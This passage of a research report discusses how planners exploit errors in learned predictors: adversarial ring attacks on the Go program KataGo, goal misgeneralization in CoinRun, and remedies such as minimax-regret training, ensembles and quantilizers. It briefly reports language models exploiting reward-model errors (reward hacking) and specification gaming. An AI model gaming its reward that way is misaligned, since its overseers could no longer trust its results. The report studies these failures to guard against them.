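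The team then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker, which learned to capture rings. It won all 1,048 of its games against this version of KataGo when it played without search. Against KataGo without the restriction, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, which is already enough search to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. It won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the drop from 97.3% is too large to be explained that way.

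The attacker is a poor player. On a public server it ranked at about novice level, and an amateur on the team beat it easily.

In one typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the attacker began a small square group that looked dead, and KataGo's stones gradually formed a ring around it. From move 74 the attacker spent over a hundred moves surrounding the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and would then have won by a huge margin, but it played elsewhere. In most such games, KataGo predicted a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture.

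How a planner ranks moves helps explain this. Suppose the network gives every position with the ring intact a 99% chance of winning. A move that saves the ring gains nothing, because the ring already looks safe to the network, and it gives up a few points elsewhere. If that lowers its score to 98.9%, the search ranks almost any other move above it. KataGo's search assumes that the opponent will choose the replies that score worst for KataGo, but this doesn't help while every reply leads to a position where the ring still looks safe.

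### Wu's explanation

David Wu, who created KataGo, traces the error to how its network passes information across the board. The network is *convolutional*, which means each layer updates a point using only the points right next to it. Information from the far end of a large group therefore has to travel point by point through dozens of layers.

A simple way to count liberties under this restriction is for each stone to take the running total that arrives from one side, add its own liberties, and hand the sum to the next stone. If $\ell_i$ is the number of liberties that stone $i$ contributes and $m_i^{(t)}$ is the total that reaches it at layer $t$, then

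$$m_{i+1}^{(t+1)} = m_i^{(t)} + \ell_i$$

In a line of stones, the first stone receives nothing, so the totals soon stop changing. Adding the totals that arrive from both sides to a stone's own liberties then gives the correct count. The same method works for branching groups.

Because a ring has no first stone, the running total of liberties returns to where it started and counts the same liberties again. Suppose a square ring of 20 stones has 5 liberties, each touching one stone. After 40 layers the total has gone around twice, so every stone receives a count of 10 from each direction. The group then appears to have about 20 liberties, four times the real number, and looks safe when it is in danger.

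To count correctly, the network would need a more complicated method that tracks which liberties it has already included, and training puts little pressure on it to learn one. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in less than 0.1% of ordinary games, so mistakes on them barely affect the average error, as with the proxy plan that turned up once in every 1,000 plans. Small rings, such as the stones around a single enclosed point, are very common and easy to recognize within a few layers. Wu has said he is over 70% confident in the general idea of a local method combined with scarce data.

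### Tests of the explanation

If the ring itself causes the error, breaking it should make the error go away. *Adversarial Policies* tested this by swapping the colours of one or two stones, chosen so that the ring was no longer complete but the best next move, the number of liberties and the fate of every group stayed the same. The score changed by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered boards very differently.

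The team also compared the network's internal activity on such pairs of boards. The clearest differences were in a few of the 256 channels in layer 26. These channels also differed between the original network and a later one trained on rings. When the ring was already broken, changing another stone had no unusual effect on these channels.

This is good evidence that KataGo responds to the ring and not to some other feature of the attack. It is weaker evidence for double counting, because nobody has found the counting procedure inside the network. KataGo receives some liberty counts from a hand-written routine, so a miscount of the points next to a group may not fully explain the error. The network must still estimate whether the group can gain liberties or become safe later, and it might pass that information around the ring in the same faulty way.

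If this explanation is right, a network without the neighbour-to-neighbour restriction might do better. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go program that uses a *vision transformer*, a type of network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information within a single layer. FAR.AI, the research institute behind the project, reports in *Vision transformer* that the program won two of three games against professionals. Its one loss followed a complicated opening that other Go programs have also handled badly.

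The transformer misjudged rings too. The original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. So convolution can't be the sole cause, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines the two designs. Tseng and colleagues report that this hybrid resisted the attack better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

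The scarcity of rings in training could still explain the failure, since both types of network learned from self-play. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program that plays only against a copy of itself has little incentive to explore. If both sides rate a ring as safe, neither tries to capture it, so the training games seldom show that it can die. Correcting the mistake therefore depends on an opponent that can exploit it.

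### What more search corrected

The attacker's falling win rate suggests that search helps KataGo, but it is an imperfect measure of how much. The attacker modeled KataGo as playing without search, so its predictions of KataGo's moves got worse as KataGo searched more. The attacker lost 9 of its 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, but in 5 of those losses it blundered after reaching a won position, so KataGo fell into the trap in at least 46 of the 50 games.

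A cleaner test holds the position fixed. A Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost at about 1,600 visits per move to an earlier version of the attacker. In each game, the expert found the last position from which KataGo could still have won. The team then gave KataGo more visits at these positions and recorded which move it ranked first.

| Visits | Winning move | Unclear move | Losing move |
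|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The network was the same throughout, so the improvement came from search alone. Once a simulated line of play includes the capture, the ring is gone from the board. The search then replaces the network's wrong estimate with one for a position that the network evaluates accurately.

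But the required search grows quickly with the number of moves before the capture. In games from the ten-million-visit matches, the decisive mistake came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games against KataGo at low search budgets. If there were three plausible moves to search at every turn, two extra moves would multiply the work by nine. The attacker probably learned to set deeper traps because it had trained against KataGo at increasing search budgets.

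The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits on each. It chose a losing move in all five. Unlimited search would solve any Go position, but no realistic amount of search removes this weakness.

### Stones that should make no difference

KataGo's predictors have weaknesses besides rings. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from recorded games and added one or two pointless stones, mostly in areas that one player already controlled. They used a strong version of KataGo with 800 simulations to check that the additions changed neither the likely winner nor the best move. Amateur players confirmed that the stones were meaningless in 90% of a sample.

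Without search, adding one stone could make KataGo's estimated chance of winning differ by at least 50 percentage points from the stronger version's estimate for the same board in 99% of the games, averaged over five sets of records. In 70% of the games, one added stone could make KataGo choose a losing move. So its value network was easier to mislead than its policy prior.

Lan and colleagues then varied the number of search simulations on 19 of the games. With two added stones, they could still mislead the value estimate in 58% of games at 50 simulations, and the choice of move in 68%. With one added stone, they could change the choice of move in 84% of games without search, 100% with five simulations and 21% with 50. The rise at five simulations is only three games, though it is consistent with a search too small to correct the network's values but large enough to override a good initial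 choice of move.

These errors look less coherent than the misjudged rings. Lan and colleagues found that KataGo's policy depended heavily on which move came last. When they averaged its outputs for two move orders that led to the same board, the success rate of the one-stone attack on the policy fell from 84% to 58%. *Adversarial Policies* also objects that the added stones make KataGo's own last move look like a strange blunder, so the position is unlike any it would reach in play. The ring attack uses only legal moves from the start of a normal game.

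### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, Wu had about 0.08% of KataGo's training games start from positions with rings. He chose these positions by hand and added contrasting examples in which the same group had different numbers of liberties. Within about five months, the original attacker won none of 400 games against the newest network when KataGo used search.

The team resumed training the attacker against the improved networks, and it began to win again. It still captured rings, but now built them at the side of the board instead of in the corner. Its win rate against the old network fell from 97.3% to 55.8%, so it had adapted to the new network's particular mistakes.

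Attackers kept finding new positions that the networks misjudged as Wu and others added earlier ones to the training. *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports results against the network from December 2023, which *Positional adversarial training* identifies as the strongest of that month. Tseng and colleagues also attacked a network from May 2024, after Wu had added examples of their earlier attacks to its training.

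They also tried a more systematic defence. Starting from the 2022 network, they trained KataGo against the attacker, then the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest attacker, and the rest were self-play. KataGo learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, but a newly trained attacker could still beat the final version.

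| Program attacked | Visits per move | Won by an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, hand-made positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| the same | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| the same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer, no defence | 65,536 | 78% |

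None of the defences in the table worked against an attacker that could adapt. Training the final attacker in the nine-round experiment took 26% of the computation that had gone into training the defended KataGo. The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences.

The defences did make attacks harder. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defended KataGo's computation, won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Against the undefended network, the original attacker had improved quickly at 4,096 visits once it could win at lower visit counts.

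All but one of the effective attacks that Tseng and colleagues describe involve rings. The exception is a "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot capture one back because a rule forbids repeating earlier positions. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but search weakened it more than it weakened the ring attacks.

Humans see the ring attacks as minor variations on one trap, and a beginner can learn to avoid them all from a short explanation. Wu points out that there are many tactical situations, because rings differ in size, the space they enclose, the strength of the group inside and how many liberties each side has. KataGo seems to learn these cases one at a time. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels largely taught agents to follow it. In Go, a small share of corrective examples taught KataGo to resist the attacks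 it had seen, but not to judge rings in general.

The newest network in these experiments is from May 2024, and KataGo has continued to train since. More recent results concern its ordinary strength. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, reported that in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, became the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, after receiving a handicap of two extra stones. Shin lost the first game badly but won the match 2–1, according to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. In the earlier research, the team's Go expert, a much weaker player than Shin, used the ring attack without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games, and won again after giving the bot a handicap of nine stones.

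### A wrong forecast more than a wrong goal

The case closely resembles goal misgeneralization. KataGo's training feedback was correct, since it came from the true results of its games. Its value network learned a rule that worked in nearly all of those games but failed in unusual positions. The program also kept most of its skill and usually led comfortably until it lost the ring.

But the error seems to be in KataGo's forecast of whether the ring will survive, not in its goal. Looking further ahead with the true dynamics corrects a wrong forecast, as in the corridor example, and it did so in most of the ten test positions. If KataGo's network assigned value to rings in themselves, its search would favor moves that build them, and rings would be common in self-play. They are rare there, and an opponent needs many moves to lure KataGo into one.

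A more direct test would use positions in which KataGo has a safe ring but is too far behind on points to win. A network that only overestimates the safety of rings should predict a loss, whereas one that assigns value to rings themselves should still give the position a high score. The ring error would qualify as goal misgeneralization in either case under Byrnes's broader definition, which also covers wrong forecasts.

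The case also differs from failures in which a planner's own search leads it to overrated states. Here the opponent did most to bring about the misjudged position, and KataGo's search then chose moves that left the ring in danger. More search made the ring attack less successful but made Bakshi and Bose's robot arm fail more often. Both planners had perfect dynamics, but KataGo's search could also reach captures and finished games, where its mistake became obvious. The robot's search could judge plans only by the learned reward, however many it compared.

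## Tests of remedies

Designers can protect a planner by improving its predictors or by changing how its search uses them. Several remedies reduce scattered errors, which mislead the planner in different directions, but have little effect on a coherent proxy such as the wall in CoinRun.

### Moving the coin in training

The most direct remedy is to train on situations where the proxy and the reward differ. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of training levels made CoinRun agents go for it far more often, and that moving it in more levels helped further.

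Variation that doesn't separate the proxy from the reward helps less. In another experiment, a mouse agent searched a maze for cheese that was always in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner. The agent kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

A short calculation shows how a few moved coins could correct a reward head. Suppose an agent reaches the wall in every level and finds a coin there, worth 10, in 98% of them. A head that detects only walls does best by predicting the average, 9.8. Its mean squared error at the wall is then

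$$0.98 \times 0.2^2 + 0.02 \times 9.8^2 \approx 1.96$$

A head that detects the coin has zero error. If the coin never moves, a head that detects the wall also has zero error, so the two fit the data equally well. If the coin moves in one level in 100,000, the wall detector's error is only 0.001, and training can easily stop before correcting it.

In this experiment, Langosco and colleagues measured what the agents did, not the values their critics assigned. The actor and critic in the original agents had learned different proxies, so an actor might go for the coin while its critic still assigns more value to the wall. Moving coins is easy in a simulator and doesn't slow planning, but designers have to know which feature to vary.

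### Minimax-regret training

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested a method that doesn't require designers to identify the proxy. Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels, so it can tolerate failure in rare ones. Their method minimizes the regret in the worst level $\theta$:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)\Big]$$

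An *adversary* is a procedure that searches for training levels where the current policy $\pi$ earns much less than the best policy $\pi'$ would. If the agent runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, the adversary selects levels with the cheese away from the corner.

Two theorems concern levels where pursuing the proxy can reduce the true return by more than some amount $C$. These levels make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels and a fraction $\beta$ of the deployment levels. In the rest, any policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. The theorems assume that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

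Under ordinary training, if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, a policy that fully pursues the proxy can count as nearly optimal. It loses at most 1 on a fraction $\alpha$ of levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. In deployment it loses more than $\beta C$. With $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.5$, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.5 in deployment.

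Under minimax-regret training, every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum is provably within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in deployment, if the adversary can choose the deployment levels in training. The policy observes which level it is in, so a single policy can be best in every level, which makes the optimal maximum regret zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level the adversary can choose.

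Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three types of maze. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first and on a dish in the second. In the third, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and most training levels had few keys and many chests, while test levels had many keys and few chests. Ordinary training generalized correctly only when about 10% of training levels separated the proxy from the goal, or 1% in the dish maze. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. Agents trained with the most capable adversary, which could edit levels and knew the best possible return in each, remained robust in all three mazes at every positive percentage tested, down to one level in 100,000.

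Designers rarely know the best possible return in a level, so a practical substitute is the highest return that any attempt at the level has achieved, which can be far too low. In the keys-and-chests maze, agents seldom achieved a high return by chance in the levels that mattered, so the method underestimated regret in those levels. Training with the level-editing adversary then did worse than ordinary training. The method also requires correct rewards in unusual levels and extra computation to search for those levels.

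These experiments trained policies without planning. The guarantee would also cover a planner's behaviour at one fixed search budget, if training achieved low regret at that budget. It wouldn't show that the reward head is accurate on states a longer search would reach. To train a reward head this way, the adversary would have to look for levels where the planner's chosen plans earn much less than predicted, repeat this at larger search budgets, and obtain the true rewards. Training a value network would also require full returns from those levels, earned by the policy the planner will follow in deployment.

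Minimax-regret training can correct a coherent proxy because the same mistake appears in many levels. Scattered errors also cause regret, but the adversary may have to find them one at a time, much as attackers kept finding new rings of stones that KataGo misjudged.

### Searching among familiar plans

Designers can also leave the predictors unchanged and keep the search close to the training data. MuZero does this with a policy prior and CriticJEPA with learned proposals, while other planners penalize uncertain predictions. *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead changed what the planner searches over.

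Many planners start by drawing random actions from a bell curve. For a four-legged robot with eight joints, these actions produce twitches, but the dynamics model was trained on coordinated steps. Skill-JEPA trains a network to compress each stretch of four actions into a short code, called a *skill*, and to turn the code back into actions suited to the robot's current state. Training also pushes the codes towards the bell curve that the planner draws from, so a random code usually produces a movement like those in the data.

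The table shows success rates averaged over three world models. The first two rows also average over four standard tasks, and the others come from a maze for the four-legged robot.

| Distance to the goal | Raw actions | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 87% | 92% |
| 80 steps | 42% | 62% |
| One maze cell | 49% | 83% |
| Two maze cells | 0.4% | 38% |
| Three maze cells | 0% | 21% |
| Four maze cells | 0% | 6% |

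The improvement depended on matching the codes to the planner's starting distribution. When Couso Coddou and colleagues removed that part of the training, skills were no better than raw actions on one of the standard tasks and worse on the other three. Skills mainly improved the model's accuracy on the plans that the planner tried first, and didn't improve it on recorded data.

A bound explains why. Let $e$ be the model's prediction error, which cannot exceed $B$. Let $q$ be the distribution of skills that the data contain for the current state, and $\pi_0$ the distribution from which the planner first draws. Then

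$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{q}[e] + B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

The second term is a tenth of $B$ when the KL divergence is 0.02, but it equals $B$ when the divergence is 2, and the bound is then useless.

The bound covers only the first candidates and a single prediction step. It also applies to the average candidate's error, but the planner acts on the candidate with the best score, whose error may be much larger. After the first round, the planner shifts its search towards the best candidates and can leave the familiar region again. On one navigation task with goals 80 steps away, picking the best skill from a single round succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 69% when the search was refined over several rounds.

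Keeping the planner close to familiar plans addresses the scattered errors that a model makes about unfamiliar ones. In these experiments the score was the distance to a goal image, so the planner had no learned reward to exploit. This remedy would do little for the CoinRun critic, because running to the wall is the most familiar plan. The restriction also makes the planner less likely to find the best plan when that plan is unlike anything in the data.

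### Cautious scores

A planner can also score plans with an *ensemble*, several predictors trained from different random starting weights. The usual cautious score is a *lower confidence bound*,

$$\bar U(p) - k\,\sigma(p)$$

where $\bar U(p)$ is the average of the predictors' scores for plan $p$, $\sigma(p)$ is their standard deviation, and $k$ sets how strongly disagreement counts against the plan. Designers use such scores when an agent learns from fixed data and can't test its predictions by acting.

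Here is a made-up example with five critics and $k = 1$:

| Plan | Scores from the five critics | Average | Cautious score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump into an unfamiliar area | 12, 4, 5, 3, 6 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Fetch the coin | 5, 5, 4, 6, 5 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 5 |
| Run to a bare wall | 8, 8, 9, 8, 7 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 0 |

A planner that used only the first critic would jump into the unfamiliar area. The cautious score ranks that plan last, because only one critic greatly overrates it. But the plan that goes to the bare wall still scores highest. All five critics were trained on levels where the coin was beside the wall, so they can make the same mistake without disagreeing.

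In the earlier experiments with learned rewards, averaging removed the failures in McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid, but Bakshi and Bose's reward models had many mistakes in common.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles of reward models with language models and found the same limit. The ensembles reduced *reward hacking*, in which the language model exploits the reward model's errors. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Some hacks remained because every member made similar errors.

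More data doesn't always make disagreement within an ensemble a better warning of error. With enough data, the ensemble's members can agree on the best model their design allows, even if that model is still wrong. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem in dynamics models.

One paper uses a simple game to compare measures of uncertainty. An agent loses reward for walking right along a corridor but sometimes finds a prize at the end, which two lights signal. The prize follows a fixed pattern over time, but the agent's model can't represent that pattern. It treats each light as having an independent one-in-three chance of being on, so it predicts a prize one time in nine. Agents that relied on this model while learning never found a good policy.

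One measure of uncertainty was so cautious that the agent did about as well as it would have without a model. Another measured how much the returns varied across simulated futures, and it worked well in a game with two lights. In a version with ten lights, the model's predicted chance of a prize fell to one in 59,049. The simulated futures almost never included a prize, so their returns varied little, and the agent did worse than one without a model. The researchers' own method calculates upper and lower limits on the predicted return instead of sampling futures, and it supported planning more reliably.

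Ensembles thus mainly help with scattered errors. They multiply the compute needed for training and scoring, and a large $k$ can make the planner reject good plans just because they are unfamiliar.

### Predictors that rely on different features

An ensemble can expose a coherent proxy if its members rely on different features. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) analyses two classifiers that have each learned two reliable features and three *spurious* ones, which matched the answer only in training. If the classifiers share no features, their average uses four reliable features and six spurious ones. The average fails less often than either classifier alone because six different spurious features are less likely to point to the same wrong answer. However, averaging a classifier with a much weaker one can work worse than using the stronger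 one alone.

Different random starting weights may not produce this variety when one feature is much easier to learn. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) trains ensemble members to rely on different features. It criticizes an earlier method whose two output layers share the rest of the network. The shared part can discard a harder feature if an easier one predicts the answer equally well, and the output layers can't recover it. Several critics built on one shared network could likewise all lose information about the coin.

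Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a related method on goal misgeneralization itself, using *CoinRun*. They trained an agent on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then let it collect images from 50 new levels without rewards. A proprietary algorithm compared these images with the training data and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. A person could then look at an example image for each and choose the correct function.

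| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves or jumps right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Maximizes the average of the two rewards | 65.4% |
| Maximizes the reward that a person chose | 71.7% |

This method addresses a coherent proxy in a learned reward function, which a planner could also use, but Armstrong and colleagues trained policies on these rewards and didn't run a planner. The method requires images from the new environment before deployment. The best result also required a person's judgement, and the agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels.

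Without that judgement, more caution could leave a planner with nothing to aim for. Suppose it scored each event by the lower of the two rewards. Reaching a bare wall would score 0 under the coin reward, and getting a coin in the middle of the level would score 0 under the other. The planner would not pursue the proxy, but it would also have no reason to fetch the coin.

### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* limits how strongly a planner selects for high scores. It starts with a trusted *base distribution* $D$ of actions or plans, such as those people usually choose, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ by predicted score (the top 10% when $q = 0.1$). With $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

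MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced the proposal by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its main guarantee takes only a few steps to derive. The quantilizer picks any plan $p$ with probability $Q(p) \le D(p)/q$. If each plan has a hidden cost $c(p)$ that is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_p Q(p)\,c(p) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_p D(p)\,c(p) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}$$

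A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one with $q = 0.01$ has at most a hundred times.

The earlier example with one proxy plan in 1,000 shows how this works. That plan has a score of 8 and a true value of −5, and ordinary plans have normal values and errors. If the base distribution contains these plans in the same proportions, the results are:

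| Top fraction $q$ | Chance of picking a proxy plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.2 |
| 2% | 5% | 1.4 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.2 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 0.7 |
| 0.2% | 50% | −1.3 |
| 0.1% | nearly 100% | −5.0 |

At $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer rarely picks the proxy plan and still does better than a random choice, which averages about 0. But it doesn't distinguish a plan that barely makes the top 10% from the best plan. Without the proxy plans, a maximizer with 10,000 plans would have averaged 2.7.

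Choosing $q$ is difficult. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that stricter selection can seem to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the table, the average value changes little between $q$ = 10% and 1%, then falls by more than 6 points between 1% and 0.1%. Repeated decisions also increase the risk, since a 1% chance of picking a proxy plan each time becomes a 63% chance of picking at least one over 100 decisions.

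Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) compared quantilizers with maximizers in three games whose stated rewards were flawed. In one, a simulated hopping body earned reward for leaning forward, and the maximizer leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximizers on the true score in all three games. A quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation of human play only in the hopping game, with $q = 0.01$, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Designers wrote these rewards, so the games tested specification gaming, not learned predictors.

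In principle, a quantilizer limits the harm from both scattered errors and coherent proxies, provided that harmful plans are rare in the base distribution. They would be common in CoinRun if the base distribution imitated the training runs. Nearly every plan would then go to the right-hand wall, so even $q = 1$ would give no protection.

### Rejecting targets that the planner can't reach

Some planners generate target states and then work out how to reach them. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network, the *evaluator*, to reject generated targets that the agent can't reach.

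The evaluator learns how many steps the agent needs to get from a state $s$ to a target $g$. After each step to a new state $s'$, its estimate moves towards

$$D(s,g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s',g)$$

The distance is zero on arrival and infinite if the episode ends somewhere else. The estimate for an unreachable target keeps growing because no path from $s$ reaches it. The evaluator has to learn about such targets in training, so Zhao and colleagues drew half of its examples from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from targets the planner imagined.

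One test was a grid game in which the agent must avoid lava and collect a sword and a shield before it fights a monster. The agent can't drop either item, so once it picks up the sword, it can't return to a state where it has no sword. About 3% of the imagined targets were impossible in every situation, and another 5% were possible states that the agent could no longer reach.

Such errors matter more when a plan has several intermediate targets. If 8% of targets are unreachable and errors are independent, 34% of plans with five targets will contain at least one unreachable target. Search can raise this rate by selecting impossible shortcuts. One planner in the study made plans with several targets and failed so often in the full-size game that Zhao and colleagues tested it on a smaller grid. With the evaluator, planners chose impossible targets less often and did better in levels they had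 not trained on.

Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that rejecting bad targets also reduces goal misgeneralization. This is true if the term is defined broadly enough to include competent pursuit of an impossible target. The evaluator estimates whether a target is reachable, not whether it is worth reaching. It could therefore correct a wrong forecast by rejecting an imagined prize around a corner where there is only a bare wall. But if the reward head assigns high reward to bare walls, the evaluator will approve them as targets because the agent can reach them easily.

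The remedy addresses one kind of scattered error, in the part of the planner that predicts or proposes states. An evaluator checks every target, which adds a small network calculation each time. When a target is rejected, the planner must generate another or explore more randomly. Wrongly rejecting a reachable target may lead the planner to choose a riskier one.

### Correcting predictors after deployment

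A planner can continue to receive corrective feedback after deployment if it keeps retraining its reward head on the rewards it observes. This works for both scattered errors and coherent proxies, but the planner has to make mistakes first.

Suppose a reward head predicts 10 for reaching a bare wall that is worth 0, and the next-best plan has a correct score of 3. If each visit reduces the error by a tenth, the prediction after $n$ visits is $10 \times 0.9^n$. The planner therefore makes 12 useless trips before the prediction falls below 3 and the other plan scores higher. Faster learning would reduce the number of trips but make the predictor more sensitive to noisy rewards.

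Old data can slow the correction further. If the head trains with equal weight on each of 1,000 old walls with coins and 12 new ones without, and still doesn't distinguish them, it will predict the average, about 9.9, for both. A few new examples may not be enough to teach it to use the coin. A value network that bootstraps takes longer still, because the correction has to spread back through the states that lead to the wall.

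When the first mistake is irreversible, the true reward arrives too late. If the robot falls into a pit beside the wall, retraining may help other robots that share its data, but it can't undo the loss, so the designers need a check before the robot acts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention methods that detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert, at a cost, what to do, but a familiar-looking wall might not trigger a request. A more reliable check would show a person the planner's highest-scoring outcomes, including familiar ones, though each decision would then have to wait for an answer.
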